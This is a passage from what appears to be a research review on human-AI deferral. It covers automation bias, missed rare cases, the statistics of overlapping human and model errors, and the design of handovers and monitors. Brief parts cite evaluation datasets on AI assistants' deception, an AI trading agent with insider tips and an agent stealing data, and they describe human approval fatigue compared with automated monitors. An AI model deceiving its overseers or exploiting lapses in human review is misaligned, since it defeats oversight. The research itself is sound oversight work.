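Participants in Liu and colleagues' pilot interviews may also have imagined broken legs. The 15 people interviewed tended to reject a prediction when the reasons behind it clashed with their intuitions. One objected that the model associated violent offences with keeping to the terms of release. The researchers suggest that the pattern may be real, because people accused of serious crimes could face dire consequences if they broke the terms. Letting people experiment with the inputs did not help them tell good reasons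 from bad ones. In the defendant tasks, people who could experiment during the test found the AI's help more useful but were no more accurate.

Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, found that people relied on a model more when cases came from outside its training distribution, which seems to contradict the ICPSR result. The biography task suggests how both could be true, because participants there agreed with the model slightly more often on the short, unfamiliar biographies. Liu and colleagues think this was because so little text left people unsure. An unfamiliar case can make people doubt the model, themselves, or both, and those who doubt themselves more will rely on the model when it is least reliable.

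### Corrections that are too uniform

People who suspect that a model is less reliable on unusual cases still have to decide how far to depart from it. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues studied this by letting participants adjust numerical predictions up or down. Some cases resembled the training data, and others were outliers, for which the ideal adjustment was larger. Participants' adjustments were too similar across the two kinds of case.

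For example, suppose a model's forecasts are 2 units too low on ordinary cases and 10 units too low on outliers. Someone who adds 5 to every forecast will leave the ordinary cases 3 units too high and the outliers 5 units too low. In the experiment, participants who saw a mixture of cases ended up, on average, 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than participants who saw only ordinary cases or only outliers. So people could find a suitable adjustment for either kind of case but had trouble switching between the two, which they would need to do in practice because real cases nearly always come mixed.

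A second experiment added a warning when a case's values were outliers. The warning reduced participants' distance from the best prediction by an average of 35%. An endorsement telling them that a case was within the normal range reduced it by 28%, and using both messages reduced it by 49%. The benefit also held for cases with values only just outside the range of the training data. This is a large effect for such simple messages, but about half of this excess error would remain, which is a lot in a hospital or a bank.

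In the second experiment, software compared each case's values with the training data and told the participants what it found. The result is good evidence that people respond sensibly to a flag, but little evidence about whether they would have raised one themselves. This kind of check also works only when a case has a value that is out of range, which a photograph of a scar doesn't have, nor does a patient whose relevant history is missing from the file.

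A check like this can also miss an odd combination of ordinary values. In an experiment in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), 800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model's estimates were too high for two apartments with unusual layouts. About half the participants could see how the model calculated its price, and the rest saw only the price. Seeing the calculation made people less likely to correct the model's mistake, apparently because the extra detail took up their attention. A red message pointing out the strange layout narrowed the difference between the groups.

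### Call screeners who overrode faulty scores

The most encouraging evidence comes from people doing their real jobs. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that calculates a risk score from 1 to 20 using hundreds of items of government data. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home was high enough, the tool marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that a technical fault had corrupted some of the inputs, often by returning zeros, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong.

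In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores with the right inputs and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners chose to investigate nearly 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. Social workers then visited the investigated families, and their decisions supported the screeners' choices. They opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, and for 15% of the others in that range.

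Workers were less successful with scores that were too high, which they tended to discount only at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of the cases that the tool marked for mandatory investigation and 57% of those marked only because of the fault, compared with about 45% of all cases. Some of the families marked because of the fault may have needed a visit for other reasons, but the displayed score seems to have influenced workers somewhat even when it was wrong.

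De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute much of the success to what the workers could see. The workers had heard the call, which the tool had not processed, and could open the county's records, where the family's history was correct even when the tool had received a zero. They had also learned to judge cases before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers hired later would do as well. The worry is reasonable because people can lose skills they leave to AI.

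The workers may not have noticed that anything was wrong with a score. Someone who forms an opinion from the call and the records, and gives the score only some weight, will depart from it most often when it is furthest from the facts. Whether the worker detected an error or just reached a better conclusion makes no difference to the family, but it matters to someone designing a trigger, because a worker who never feels that a case is strange will not report it as strange. The usable signal may be disagreement between the worker's judgment and the score.

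The faulty scores also came from bad inputs rather than novel cases. The county had built the tool on years of similar referrals, and it would have scored these ones as intended with the right inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues define a correct score as the one the tool should have displayed, so their comparison mostly shows workers compensating for input errors. It doesn't show them recognising a family whose circumstances were unlike anything in the training data. With such a family, the worker might also have no relevant experience and no record to consult. The finding applies best to novel cases where the person has a fact that the model lacks, as with the removed mole.

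### Following bad advice

Over-reliance, or automation bias, means accepting wrong advice when one could have known better. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. A model that labels a novel case with high confidence can lead to both errors, since the person sees a definite answer and no warning.

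Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, describe an experiment with 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. Sometimes they worked alone, and sometimes they saw an AI's estimate of the chance that the patient would need emergency attention, its notes on the relevant vital signs, or both.

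Participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI when the estimates were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding the notes to the estimates made no significant difference. The algorithm did badly on some cases that participants working alone had found easy, so ideally people would have handled those cases themselves. But when participants saw a misleading estimate on those cases, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

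The experimenters selected cases to cover a wide range of AI performance, so the figures don't show how often such harm would occur on a ward. Nearly all the participants were students, but the main point probably holds for other people too. A test of people working alone can greatly overstate what they will notice when they can see an AI's answer. Morey and colleagues found no sign that the participants were lazy or deliberately left the decision to the AI. The AI's estimate seems to have changed how they read the patient's data.

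Experiments with other people and tasks had similar results. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations brought no significant improvement. *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) found that people trusted wrong recommendations even on tasks they usually got right. Knowing a lot about machine learning did not prevent this, and neither did a notice that the system was not confident. The notice's failure weakens the case for relying on a display of the model's confidence and leaving the person to decide what to do.

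Attitudes towards AI are also linked to how well people catch its errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked data that an AI had extracted from tables of emissions figures. Those with a more favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected. Those with a more negative view changed more entries, including some that were right, but were more accurate overall. This is a correlation, and more than half of the annotators did not answer the survey about attitudes. The experiment also varied the AI's accuracy on the first three screens, but this had no effect on how annotators treated the next seven.

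People adjust their trust in a model over time, but they base it on familiar cases. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) asked people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. Most people felt confident about the first 20 predictions, although the majority view was sometimes wrong. The researchers had the model agree with the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of these predictions and gave no feedback about who was right. The more often the model had agreed with people, the more they followed it on the next ten predictions. In a second experiment, Lu and Yin revealed the model's overall accuracy on the early predictions, and people then relied mostly on that figure.

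Agreement is a sensible guide to a model's reliability if the person and the model make independent errors. If they have the same bias, agreement makes an unreliable model look trustworthy. Overall accuracy is a better guide on average, but, as described earlier, novel cases barely affect it. A dermatologist who has agreed with an algorithm on several hundred familiar lesions has good reason to trust it on similar lesions, but not on an unfamiliar case such as a scar.

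### Why rare cases go unseen

Novel cases are usually rare, and people are more likely to miss things when they are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated this in 2005 with an artificial version of baggage screening, in which volunteers looked for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Only the frequency of the tools changed, so they were no harder to see when they were rare.

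One explanation is that people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and become readier to answer "nothing there". Another is that they answer so fast that they press the wrong key. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff showed in 2007 that volunteers caught most of their misses if they could correct their previous response. That suggests an undo button would help, but hasty key presses seem unlikely to fully explain misses by experts who take their time. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same images in a session where half the images showed cancer, they missed 12%.

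Unlike the volunteers and the radiologists, someone watching for novel cases doesn't know what to look for, and may have to find something rarer. In the running example, 100 of 100,000 cases are novel, so a person who reviews 200 cases a day would see about one a week. The example assumes that people miss 40% of novel cases. This is higher than the 30% miss rate for both tools and cancers, but the true rate may well be higher still.

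The best-known demonstration that experts can overlook something they are not looking for also involved radiologists. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Wolfe asked 24 of them to search chest scans for lung nodules, which are small growths that may be cancer. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty radiologists did not report seeing it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. This is an example of inattentional blindness, where a person paying attention to one thing can fail to see another in plain view.

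It would be unfair to call the radiologists negligent, because their task was to find nodules, a gorilla has no medical meaning, and each of them had only one chance to see it. Their expertise may have helped a little, since none of 25 untrained observers saw the gorilla. The result matters for deferral because reviewers are usually also asked to look for something specific. Someone checking whether an AI's label of "basal cell carcinoma" is right will look for signs of that cancer, but is not asked whether the lesion fits any diagnosis on the AI's list.

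Better AI can make the problem worse, because people gain less from checking when mistakes are rarer. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this incentive and finds that a strong algorithm can produce worse joint results than a weaker one. A field experiment then tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés. Those with a higher-quality AI put in less effort and assessed applicants less accurately than those with a lower-quality one. If reviewers of medical or financial cases behave similarly, improving the model on familiar cases could increase the number of novel cases that go unnoticed.

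### When people do notice

The hotline workers and the nursing students both had information besides the AI's output, so access to other information does not by itself explain why the hotline workers did so much better. The workers had heard the call themselves, had experience of deciding without a score, and received only a number, which they were free to weigh against everything else. The students had a patient's vital signs, but they had less experience and saw an estimate of the same thing they were rating. No experiment has separated these factors. Still, the comparison suggests that people are more likely to catch a problem when they form their own view before the AI's answer can influence it, and when some of their information comes from a source the model did not use.

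To recognise the first two kinds of novelty, new conditions and new categories, a person also has to know what was in the model's training data. This information is easy to provide but seldom given. A dermatologist who knows which eight conditions an algorithm was trained on can recognise that a scar is outside its range without being especially alert. The participants in Liu and colleagues' experiment would have needed only one sentence about the ages in the training data. Even then, they might have forgotten it by the tenth case, which is a reason to attach a warning to the case itself, like those in *Warnings and Endorsements*.

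Teaching people that AI makes mistakes does not necessarily teach them which advice to reject. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) reports an experiment in which 234 people used AI advice to distinguish genuine hotel reviews from fakes. Before the main task, some of them practised on eight reviews in which the AI was wrong half the time. They corrected its explanations, judged whether its advice was right and received feedback. This training was meant to teach them when to trust the AI, but they underestimated its accuracy, which was 80% in the main task, relied on it less overall and were no better at telling which advice to reject. The AI's low accuracy during practice probably contributed, so a more representative set of examples might do less harm.

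Reviewers who are more sceptical in general will flag more familiar cases as well as more novel ones. To test whether reviewers are recognising novel cases or are just more sceptical, a team can give them the same mixture of cases as the model, with the novel ones as rare as is practical. Reviewers should judge whether each case is unlike those the model was trained on, separately from giving their answer. This separates noticing a novel case from knowing what to do about it, which matters because people are also poor at choosing which hard cases to delegate. Half the reviewers should see the AI's answer first and half should not, since the nursing experiment suggests that seeing it could make a large difference.

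As with the model, the team should count false alarms on hard but familiar cases separately. If reviewers flag 60% of the scars and 50% of the familiar lesions that experts disagree about, they are mostly detecting difficulty. Most flags are likely to be false alarms here too. In the stream of 100,000 cases, reviewers who catch 60 of the 100 novel cases and wrongly flag 2% of the familiar ones will produce 2,058 flags, of which about one in 34 is a novel case.

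## Measuring how far human and model blind spots overlap

In the running example, the model fails to flag 30 of the 100 novel cases and a person fails to flag 40. From these rates alone, the number of cases both miss could be anywhere from 0 to 30, depending on how far their blind spots overlap. A blind spot is a kind of case on which a person or model errs, or fails to notice novelty, without any sign of doubt.

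To measure the overlap, a team needs results from the person and the model on the same cases. Nearly all such published data record wrong answers rather than missed novel cases, but the overlap is calculated the same way for both.

### The two-by-two table

The team takes cases with known answers, has the person and the model answer each one separately, and counts the four possible outcomes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, did this for 3,957 items from eight datasets, with 416 people recruited online. Some items asked whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, others whether a household robot should refuse a task, and others which statements about a culture were true. Three people answered each item without help, and their most common answer counted as the human one. These are the results alongside Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language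 model from Anthropic:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

The model was wrong on 34.7% of all items. People would fix about 37% of these errors (12.7% of all items), but they would also spoil about 24% of the model's correct answers (15.5% of all items). A rule that selects one of the two answers can score at most 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%, which it would reach by picking the right answer whenever either side has it.

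The accuracy of a real deferral policy is

model's accuracy + errors fixed − correct answers spoiled,

with each term as a share of all cases. Sending everything to people fixes 12.7% and spoils 15.5%, which brings accuracy down to 62.5%.

The gap between 65.3% and 78.0% is probably larger than most teams would find in their own work. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, since a nearly perfect model leaves people little to fix. They rejected one set of tests for hidden flaws in code because the model scored 95.8%. Sonnet 4.6 is also no longer among the strongest models, and a stronger one would make fewer errors for people to correct.

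Errors in the answer key affect the table too. Shi and colleagues required at least 90% of a dataset's labels to be accurate, so up to 10% could be wrong. If the key is wrong and both the human and the model are right, the item counts as a shared error. In one transcript, the key marked the model wrong for judging that an AI agent was behaving suspiciously, and people seemed to have followed the model's verdict. When the researchers read the transcript, they found the data theft the model had described. So some of the 22.0% may not be errors.

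### Why equal accuracy reveals nothing about overlap

Suppose a person and a model each get 80 of 100 cases right, and a perfect chooser picks the right answer whenever either of them has it. If they fail on the same 20 cases, the chooser also scores 80. If their errors are unrelated, they both fail on about 4 cases, and the chooser scores about 96. If they never fail on the same case, the chooser scores 100. Their individual accuracy is the same in all three situations, but in the first, combining them has no benefit.

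The phi correlation (φ) measures overlap by comparing the share of cases that both get wrong, b, with the share expected if their errors were independent. If the person's error rate is e₁ and the model's is e₂, then

φ = (b − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂)).

In the table, b is 0.220 and e₁e₂ is 0.375 × 0.347 = 0.130. Dividing the difference, 0.090, by the denominator, 0.230, gives a φ of 0.39. Shi and colleagues report a φ of 0.41 on their 3,163 held-out items.

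Research on vision more often uses error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced in *Beyond accuracy*. This is Cohen's kappa (κ), a standard measure of agreement, applied to whether each answer was right or wrong:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The people and the model in the table were both right or both wrong on 71.8% of items. If their errors were independent, this would happen on 53.8% of items, so κ is 0.180 / 0.462, or 0.39 again. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows that κ is also a rescaled covariance. The two measures are therefore identical when the accuracies are equal and close when they are similar. A value of zero means that errors coincide as often as they would by chance.

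*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ, for two equally accurate decision-makers, as the share of cases on which one would have to copy the other's result, right or wrong, while answering the rest independently. The paper also explains that κ can mislead, because it cannot get near 1 if the two accuracies differ a lot and is always 0 if one side is perfect. κ is also noisy. Even with 400 cases, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, enough to obscure the difference between a moderately independent reviewer and a much less independent one.

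In one experiment, Geirhos and colleagues showed people and neural networks pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average κ was 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between people and a standard network. Two networks with quite different designs had a κ of 0.71. Taken alone, the low κ between people and the network suggests that people would be excellent partners for a model, because their errors hardly overlap beyond chance.

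More recent results are less favourable. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people on images designed to be unfamiliar to models trained on huge web collections. *HumanVQA* (2026), which used questions about images, found about 0.4 for the best combinations of model and viewing condition, compared with up to 0.63 between one participant and the others. The tasks differ too much to establish a trend, but it would be unwise to assume that a current model's errors are nearly independent of a person's.

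The overlap also depends on the person. Among the ten observers in *More Accurate, Less Human*, κ between pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. A team should therefore measure the overlap with the people who will review its cases. Shi and colleagues' figure of 0.41 is for the majority answer of three people, which may overlap with a model's more or less than a single reviewer's answer does.

### A less accurate partner can be more useful

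Shi and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model. The correlation between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model's errors and people's. Choosing the correct answer whenever either model had it would score 74.9% on the test items, while doing the same with people and either model would score 78.1% to 79.1%. Gemini was slightly more accurate than the people, but it shared more errors with Sonnet, and people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. Anyone who plans to use a second model as a monitor has reason to check first how much its errors overlap with those of the model it will monitor.

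The errors that people could fix were concentrated in particular kinds of item. In one group of household tasks, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only 2 that people accepted. But people also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet rightly accepted, while Sonnet refused 1 that people accepted. In reports by an AI trading agent that had received insider tips, Sonnet wrongly labelled as deceptive 31 honest messages that people judged correctly. People made the opposite mistake on 2. An overall φ of 0.41 does not show these differences, so a team with enough data should make a separate table for each kind of case.

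The rules that Shi and colleagues tested mostly failed to exploit such patterns. They tried several rules for choosing between the human's and the model's answers, across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and human-model pairing. Even when they kept only the rule that did best on the test items in each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the human or the model alone, whichever was more accurate, though some combinations did gain. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project that improved on its model by only 0.4 points, although people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items.

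The rules failed mainly because the signals were poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73, and Gemini's had 0.68. One rule compared how consistently the model repeated its answer with how much the three people agreed, and kept the model's answer in a tie. On 39 unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so the rule kept it even though the people were right. These were blind spots because nothing in the model's behaviour suggested doubt. A perfect chooser would have corrected all 39, but it would need to be told which side was right.

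### Overlap as images get harder

A φ measured on mild cases may not hold for more extreme ones. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared 31 vision models with people on blurred, noisy or otherwise distorted pictures of familiar objects. Amounts of blur and noise can't be compared directly, so they graded each distortion by how much it reduced people's accuracy. They then sorted the conditions into four levels, from nearly undistorted to unrecognisable.

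With moderate distortion, people still failed on the same images as each other, and for some distortions their κ even rose slightly as their accuracy fell. Xu, Dickens and colleagues suggest that mild damage mostly affects images that were already close to ambiguous. With stronger distortion, people's errors became less consistent, and models differed more in how closely their errors matched people's. Convolutional networks, an older design that processes an image in small patches, had a κ with people near zero under heavy blur or noise, while models trained on images together with text stayed closer to people. At both levels of distortion, no model's errors overlapped with people's as much as people's errors overlapped with each other. At the most extreme level people were guessing, so the comparison meant little.

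Convolutional networks were closer to people than the newer vision transformers were under moderate distortion, but further from them under strong distortion. A team that measured overlap on slightly blurred photographs could therefore choose the wrong model for very blurred ones.

People and models can share many errors even when κ is near zero. A low κ means only that their errors coincide no more often than their separate error rates imply. If a person is wrong on 60% of very blurred images and a model on 80%, independent errors coincide on 48% of the images.

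Xu, Dickens and colleagues also measured how often two decision-makers who were both wrong gave the same wrong answer. Under moderate distortion, several models came close to the level of agreement between people. The researchers attribute this to "false leads", where a damaged image suggests one particular wrong object to several observers. Making the same mistake is worse for a team than making different ones, because disagreement may prompt someone to look again, while matching answers seem to confirm each other.

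All of these images showed familiar kinds of object, so the experiment is evidence about hard cases and unfamiliar conditions, not new categories.

### The joint miss rate

For missed novelty, the team builds the same table with "flagged" and "not flagged" in place of right and wrong, using only novel cases. Let m₁ be the model's miss rate and m₂ the person's. Rearranging the definition of φ gives the share that both miss:

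joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂)).

The product m₁m₂ is the joint miss rate under independence, and the second term adds the effect of correlation. In the running example, m₁ is 0.30 and m₂ is 0.40, so the product is 0.12 and the square root is 0.2245. With a φ of 0.41, the second term adds 0.092, which brings the joint miss rate to about 0.21.

| φ between misses | Missed by both, of 100 novel cases | Caught by the person, of the model's 30 misses |
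|---|---|---|
| −0.53 (the lowest possible here) | 0 | 30 |
| 0 | 12 | 18 |
| 0.41 | 21 | 9 |
| 0.60 | 25 | 5 |
| 0.80 (the highest possible here) | 30 | 0 |

The last column shows the effect of the correlation. The person's overall miss rate is 40% in every row, but the person catches 60% of the cases the model misses if their misses are independent and only about 30% if φ is 0.41. A team that multiplied the two miss rates would expect 12 novel cases to get past both, but the true number could be nearly twice that.

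The value of 0.41 comes from wrong answers, mostly to questions that were hard rather than new. Researchers have hardly measured how often people and models miss the same novel cases, so 21% is an illustration rather than an estimate. The true overlap could be lower where the person has information the model lacks, as with the removed mole, and higher where the person sees only the model's inputs.

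Sometimes the separate accuracy rates are enough to set useful limits on how much a team could gain by choosing better between human and model. On the unseen conditions in the skin contest, the dermatologists were right on 26% of images and the algorithms on 6%. If a team had a dermatologist and an algorithm with those rates, and always chose the right answer when either gave it, it would score between 26% and 32%, depending on the overlap. Both would be wrong on at least 68% of the images. Choosing better between them would therefore help very little, and the team would need a third source, such as a tissue sample.

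When the rates are closer to the middle, the team has to count shared misses, which takes many novel cases. If it tests 100 and finds that the human and the model both missed 21, the 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate runs from about 14% to 30%. Even 100 cases are only just enough to distinguish 21% from the 12% expected under independence.

### What produces shared misses

A correlation can arise even if the person and the model have nothing in common except the cases. Suppose half of the novel cases look obviously strange, and the model and the person each miss 5% of them. The other half look ordinary, and the model misses 55% while the person misses 75%. Suppose also that within each half their misses are independent. Overall, the model still misses 30% and the person 40%. But the joint miss rate is

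½ × (0.05 × 0.05) + ½ × (0.55 × 0.75) = 0.2075,

or about 21%, which corresponds to a φ of 0.39. Nearly all the shared misses are in the ordinary-looking half. Adding another reviewer who relies on the same appearance would help mostly with the cases that someone was going to catch anyway.

Estévez Almenzar (2025), in *Human Reliance on Decision Support Systems in High-Risk Scenarios*, had two models and three people judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The models, taken together, got 363 of the 543 pairs wrong. People found it easier to correct an error when only one model had made it than when both had, which suggests that some pairs misled both people and models. On the pairs that the models got wrong, the three people agreed with each other no more than chance would predict.

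The overlap also depended on the type of error. When two photographs showed different people, the human answer was wrong on fewer than 5% of pairs, so people could correct nearly all of the models' false matches. When both showed the same person, the human answer was wrong on about 30% of pairs, so people would be much less reliable at correcting matches that the models had missed.

Training on human labels can also give a model the same blind spots as people. If the doctors who labelled the training photographs had given an unfamiliar condition the nearest familiar name, the model would learn to treat it as familiar. Reviewers with the same medical training would probably not flag it either. Shi and colleagues describe how language models, which are trained using human judgements, can similarly learn the mistakes people make under time pressure. None of these experiments measured how much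 of the overlap comes from labels. A test may also fail to reveal the overlap, because an answer key written by people with the same blind spot would count both the reviewers and the model as right. For skin lesions, laboratory analysis of tissue would be a better key than another doctor's opinion of the photograph.

The cause a team can most easily control is whether people see the model's answer before giving their own. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of assistance. In one, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason, in random order and without Sonnet's confidence. In the other, Gemini divided the problem into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. Some groups worked on the items with help, and other groups worked on the same items without it.

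| | Without help | With Sonnet's candidate answers |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| People's accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| People's accuracy where Sonnet was right | 76.3% | 83.6% |

Overall accuracy changed little, but people followed the model more closely both when it was right and when it was wrong, so they corrected far fewer of its errors. With Gemini's help, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On the deception items, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another was right, people who picked from a list of candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time, even though the list was meant to help them recognise a bad first choice.

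In one of those items, the AI trading agent told its manager that it had considered an insider tip. According to the answer key, the message was not deceptive because it disclosed the tip. All three people who worked alone agreed. The three who saw Sonnet's candidates all called it deceptive, though they were less confident than the first group. A policy that passed this item to a person because of the model's low confidence would have corrected the error only if that person had not seen the model's suggestions.

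Shi and colleagues caution that their records do not show whether they assigned people to the groups at random, so differences between the groups may explain part of the result. In the earlier project, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues also found a less harmful pattern. When their model had low confidence, they showed people its two likeliest answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right and did not change significantly when it was wrong. Still, the larger experiment fits with the one on nursing students, who misjudged easy cases after seeing a misleading estimate.

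Rebuilding the two-by-two table from the figures for Sonnet's help gives a ceiling of about 72%, down from 78.0%, and a φ of about 0.62, up from 0.39. Measured by φ, the errors of people who had seen Sonnet's suggestions were about as correlated with Sonnet's errors as Gemini's were. If seeing the model's output had the same effect on missed novelty, then of the 30 novel cases in 100 that the model misses in the running example, the person would also miss about 26 and catch only about 4.

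## Choosing who triggers the handover

Once a team has estimated the miss rates and their overlap, it can decide whose signal should start a deferral. It can let the model trigger the handover, let the person do it, let either do it, require both to agree, or use a separate monitor, such as a novelty detector or a second model. These arrangements differ in how many novel cases they catch, and even more in how much of people's time they take.

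### What each arrangement demands

When the model triggers the handover, people see only the cases it passes on. *Task delegation from AI to humans* (Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues, 2023) describes breast-screening software from the company Vara that decides the mammograms it is confident about and refers the rest to a radiologist. This reduced the radiologist's workload, and the combination missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms than either did alone. But nobody looks at a scan that the model confidently misreads. Guggenberger and colleagues also warn that people lose control of the process and that accountability becomes unclear. It would be hard to hold a radiologist responsible for a scan that never reached them.

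If the person triggers the handover, they have to look at every case. At 200 cases a day, one person would need 500 working days to review the 100,000 cases in the running example, which may be little better than having no model. This arrangement makes most sense where someone handles each case anyway, as the hotline workers did when they took the calls.

People who have to look at everything may also stop looking carefully. Claude Code, an AI coding agent that edits files and runs commands, used to ask its user's permission first by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.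 But the software vendor Hyrax describes a test by Anthropic in which people blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while a separate automated monitor blocked 89%. People's rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests, while the monitor's did not fall. Designers can describe many dangerous commands in advance, however, so the test is weak evidence that a monitor would recognise novel cases.

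If either the model or the person can trigger the handover, the model must provide a usable signal and the person must pay attention to nearly every case. If both must agree, the person can check only the cases the model flags, which takes far less time. However, the person can then cancel the model's alarms but can't trigger a handover for a case it missed.

A separate monitor can check every case without tiring, and it can use data that the model does not receive, such as the type of camera or a patient's surgical records. But a monitor built on the model's own features may miss many of the same things the model misses.

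### People and AI as delegators

Much of the case for letting the model trigger the handover rests on an experiment by Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*. They recruited 449 people online and asked each to classify 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals, choosing from ten labels illustrated with examples. The AI was an image classifier trained on ImageNet, the same collection the photographs came from.

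One group worked alone. Another group could pass any image to the AI, whose overall accuracy they knew, and were paid the same for a right answer whether they or the AI gave it. The researchers used a third group's answers to work out what would happen if the AI delegated instead. The AI would pass an image to a person whenever its top probability was below 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone. This is the earlier team rule with no penalty for asking and the same q for every image.

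| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People, delegating to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI, delegating to people | 87.0% |
| Perfect allocation | 89.9% |

People who could delegate did not do significantly better than people working alone, though they would have scored 77% by handing every image to the AI. The AI, by contrast, gained ten percentage points from delegating and came within three points of the ceiling. Only 3 of the 146 pairings did worse than the AI alone. The exact threshold mattered little, because any value from 0.65 to 0.81 gave an accuracy above 84%.

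Conditions were good for delegation in either direction because the person and the AI often made errors on different images. The ceiling of 89.9% means both were wrong on 10.1% of images, compared with 6.5% if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors (φ) was therefore about 0.19, less than half the 0.41 measured on the AI safety tasks in the previous section.

To find out why people did so badly, Fügener and colleagues compared how often people delegated each image with how hard it was. On the 59 images that at least 70% of people could classify, people sensibly delegated harder images more often, with the fitted rate rising from about 2% for the easiest to about 18% for the hardest. On the other 41 images, about 18% delegated regardless of difficulty. People could tell easy images from moderately difficult ones, but couldn't tell difficult images from nearly impossible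 ones.

Perhaps people could judge difficulty but lacked a good rule for delegating or were reluctant to use the AI. A second experiment tested this with 453 people, who rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. The researchers advised one group to delegate every image rated below 4 and enforced that rule automatically for another group.

| | Images delegated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
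| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

People followed the advice and delegated more than twice as often, but their accuracy rose by less than three points, so reluctance to delegate was not the main problem. Neither group did significantly better than the AI alone. Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lacked metaknowledge, meaning they did not know which images they could classify correctly. They delegated the images that seemed hard to them, but on difficult images, how hard an image seemed had little to do with how often people were right.

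Poor metaknowledge may not be the whole explanation. In the group without advice, people were right on 43% of the images they kept at the lowest certainty and 87% at the highest, so their ratings did track their accuracy. If people under the enforced rule were also right on 87% of the images they kept, the AI must have been right on only about 59% of the images it received to produce the overall accuracy of 77.5%. That would mean people tended to pass the AI images that were also hard for it, and knowing your own weaknesses helps only if your partner does not share them. The 87% assumption is rough, because some people in this group may have overstated their certainty to avoid losing images to the AI.

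Feedback did not solve the problem either. In a third experiment, 141 people saw the correct answer and the AI's answer after every image. They delegated 12.4% of images, compared with 12.0% in a group without feedback, and their accuracy was about the same. This suggests that showing reviewers the results isn't enough to make them good delegators, though longer or better training might be.

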